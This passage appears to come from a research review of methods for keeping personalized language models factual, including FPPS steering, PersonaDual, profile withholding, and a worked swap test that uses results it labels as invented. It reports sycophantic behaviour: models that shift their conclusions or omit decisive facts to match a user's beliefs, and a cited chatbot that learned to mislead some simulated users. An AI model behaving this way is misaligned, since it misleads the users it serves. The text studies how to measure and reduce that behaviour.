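A developer can also intervene after training. Sun and colleagues designed Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS) for models that read a user's history. It works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer on its way to the next word:

1. It compares the model with and without the history and picks the layer where the history most changes how likely the correct answer looks. In the three models tested, this was one of the upper layers.
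2. At that layer, a logistic regression reads the hidden state and estimates the probability p̂ that the history is distorting a factual answer.
3. If p̂ is above a threshold, FPPS subtracts the history's contribution, which is the hidden state with the history minus the hidden state without it.

This is the hard version. The soft version never removes the history completely. It adds γ(p̂ − 0.5) times a fixed direction that points from typical personal answers towards typical factual ones, where γ sets the strength. The mixed version steers softly below the threshold and removes the history above it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the system retrieved passages from past conversations:

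| Version | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No FPPS | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Soft | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Mixed | 80.4% | 34.8% |

The model can answer personal questions only from the user's history. Across all 12 combinations of model and personalization method, the hard version lowered scores on these questions by 1 to 10 percentage points, and the mixed version lowered them by at most 4. In the simulation where small models learned facts from larger ones, personalization had lowered the small models' accuracy by 10.5%, and the mixed version improved it by 7.0% on average.

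These are large gains, but the test made detection easy. The regression was trained on factual questions where the history had led to wrong answers and personal questions where it had helped. These came from different datasets, so the regression could do well by telling factual questions from personal ones, without detecting any distortion. An ablation is consistent with this, since most of the benefit apparently came from detecting when to drop the history. With the setup in the table, replacing the detector with a random one lowered the average of the two scores from 57.6% to 31.0%, while replacing the soft-steering direction with a random one lowered it only to 52.4%.

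FPPS requires access to a model's internals. Sun and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each combination, though they report that a broad range of thresholds works. They tested it only on histories in the prompt. For a model with user embeddings, a developer could try computing the hidden states with the user's embedding and with a generic one, then subtracting the difference. This would not remove changes that personalized training made to the shared weights.

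### Withholding the profile from factual questions

If the benefit comes from dropping the history at the right time, a simpler system could check whether a question is factual and, if so, withhold the user's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding it when a task calls for correction or warranted disagreement. A personalized model could do the equivalent by answering with the generic user embedding or switching off the user's adapter.

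Always withholding the profile has a cost, because background information can help. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDual*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose for itself between an objective mode and a personalized one. During training, the model writes equal numbers of answers in each mode. Its training signal combines a comparison within the mode and a comparison between the modes, and the two simplify to

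advantage = the answer's reward − average reward of the other mode's answers

The model therefore learns to pick whichever mode gets more reward on that kind of question. The table shows average accuracy on five objective benchmarks and on two tests in which the model chooses the answer that suits a described user.

| Model | Objective, irrelevant profile | Objective, relevant profile | Choosing for the user |
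|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 46.0% | 53.1% | 70.9% |
| Separate program picks the mode | 51.6% | 53.7% | 75.1% |
| *PersonaDual* | 54.0% | 57.5% | 77.3% |

Without any profile, the comparable accuracy on the objective benchmarks was 54.7%. *PersonaDual* came close to that with irrelevant profiles and exceeded it by almost 3 points with relevant ones. But GPT-4o wrote each relevant profile after seeing the question, so some profiles may have contained hints about the answer. The profiles described backgrounds and interests and were not designed to include a false belief about the question, so the experiment tests resistance to distraction better than it tests resistance to sycophancy.

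A system that adapts to users without changing its conclusions must decide which facts about a user matter to a question, and people don't fully agree on that. For *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of personalized reasoning, three graduate students judged which preferences were relevant in 20 scenarios. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Withholding the whole profile also fails when a question involves both a fact and a personal decision. If a user who takes a blood thinner and believes in herbal medicine asks about a herb, withholding the profile would remove the drug along with the belief.

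### The dispute over bounded personalization

All these methods assume that developers can specify what may vary between users. Gârbacea, whose rules let style vary but not accuracy, calls this bounded personalization and justifies the limit by arguing that behavior affecting other people must be the same for everyone. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three tiers: governments set outer limits, organizations set narrower ones, and users personalize within both. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) recommended a hierarchy of limits based on risk, but left open where the limits should lie and who should decide.

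Kirk and colleagues are more cautious than Gârbacea about the benefits. They don't assume that users would, on reflection, endorse what a personalized model gives them, and they list confirmation bias among the risks. They also think that learning from explicit ratings, as personalized preference training does, reinforces a user's selection biases more than learning from indirect cues does.

Critics can object that style and substance can't be clearly separated. Gârbacea lists emphasis, along with style and tone, among the things a model may adapt. But Wang and colleagues' scoring rubric counts playing down or omitting unwelcome information as a sign that the user's preferences have shaped the answer, and exempts only politeness and style. An answer about the supplement can mislead through such omissions or changes of emphasis even if every sentence in it is true.

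Tone can mislead too. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. If a model learns that one user prefers confident answers and another prefers cautious ones, the two may form different beliefs from the same facts.

In defense of personalization, Gârbacea argues that pooled models also influence people, by making them more alike. She cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models. The study supports her claim that existing models shape opinion, but it doesn't show that personalized ones would do less harm. A related point seems stronger to me than the statistic. Every answer emphasizes something, so if the emphasis isn't personalized, someone other than the user has still chosen it.

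She also proposes maximizing users' satisfaction while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints, and learning "meta-preferences", such as a wish not to be trapped in a filter bubble. Users' choices between two answers seldom reveal such a wish, so a developer would probably have to ask them about it.

The objection defeats any rule that only lists the features a model may adapt. It is weaker against a rule about results, which would let a model vary its emphasis as long as every reader learns the facts that decide the question. Gârbacea's summary table is already close to this, since it doesn't list emphasis among the features that are clearly safe to personalize. A results rule works well for the supplement, where the later trials are decisive, but less well for abortion or taxation, where people disagree about which facts are decisive. On those topics, someone with recognized authority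 would have to set the rule. Gârbacea hopes that open deliberation that people can contest can do this, as it does for laws.

### A worked swap test

A rule about results is useful only if a developer can check it. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot with an embedding for each user and wants to know whether the embeddings change its conclusions. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Write questions that reveal nothing about the person asking.** Some should have known answers, where the right reply is factual and independent of the user's beliefs, the condition that *PersistBench* (2026) uses to define sycophancy caused by memory. Others should be contested, and others should ask for advice, with all the relevant circumstances stated in the question.
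2. **Find out what users believe.** For each question, the company recruits 100 users who lean towards answer A and 100 who lean towards answer B. It asks them in a survey that it keeps out of the training data.
3. **Generate the answers.** The model answers each question several times under each embedding, because its answers vary by chance.
4. **Separate conclusions from tone.** One grader reduces each answer to a form that records the verdict, if any, and which decisive facts appear. A second grader scores the form without seeing the original wording or knowing the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader is a useful model here because it treats omission as its own type of response, one step closer to endorsement than a neutral reply. People should check a sample of the forms.
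5. **Run two controls.** One is a pooled model trained on the same choices without user embeddings. The other keeps the personalized model but randomly reassigns the embeddings among the users, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models another user's profile.

The results below are invented. In each cell, the first figure is for users who lean towards A and the second for users who lean towards B. On the questions with known answers, A is the correct answer.

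| What the graders counted | Pooled model | Personalized model | Embeddings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer: gives the true answer | 88% / 88% | 93% / 79% | 86% / 86% |
| Known answer: includes the decisive facts | 81% / 81% | 84% / 62% | 73% / 73% |
| Contested: takes side A | 10% / 10% | 41% / 13% | 27% / 27% |
| Advice: recommends option A | 55% / 55% | 64% / 46% | 55% / 55% |

The first row shows a conclusion shift. The personalized model gives correct answers 14 percentage points more often to users with correct beliefs than to mistaken users, and nothing about either group justifies the difference. This barely shows in average accuracy, which is 86% for the personalized model and 88% for the pooled model. If the personalized model had scored 80% for both groups, it would have become less accurate without becoming more sycophantic.

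The questions contain no clue to the user, so only the embedding can link an answer to that user's beliefs. To see how large a gap chance can produce, the company can shuffle the embeddings 1,000 times and calculate the gap each time, without generating new answers. The table shows the average gap across those shuffles. If almost none of them produces a gap as large as 14 points, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size.

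Mistaken users get the true verdict 79% of the time, but only 62% of the answers they receive include the facts that support it. The gap between the groups in including those facts (second row) is 22 points, and comparing verdicts alone would not show it. Critics of bounded personalization worry about this kind of selective emphasis.

On contested questions, the personalized model takes side A 28 points more often for users who already favor it. This violates OpenAI's rule that a model should stay neutral unless a user explicitly asks otherwise, because these users made no such request. A defender of steerability would also want to know how many of these answers state the values they are based on.

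The table alone isn't enough to judge the advice row, because the embeddings may reflect real differences in goals, such as how much risk a user will accept. The company could add the goal to the question ("I care most about keeping my savings safe") and run the test again. If the 18-point gap almost disappears, the model was probably using the embedding to guess the user's goals. If the gap stays, the model is more likely recommending what users hope to hear.

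A second round should use questions that state the user's belief. The pooled model can then adapt to the user too, so its gap measures ordinary sycophancy, and only the personalized model's additional gap can be attributed to personalization. The company should also check individual users as well as the two groups. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to mislead 2% of its simulated users, and two people who get very different answers could easily go unnoticed in an average over 100.
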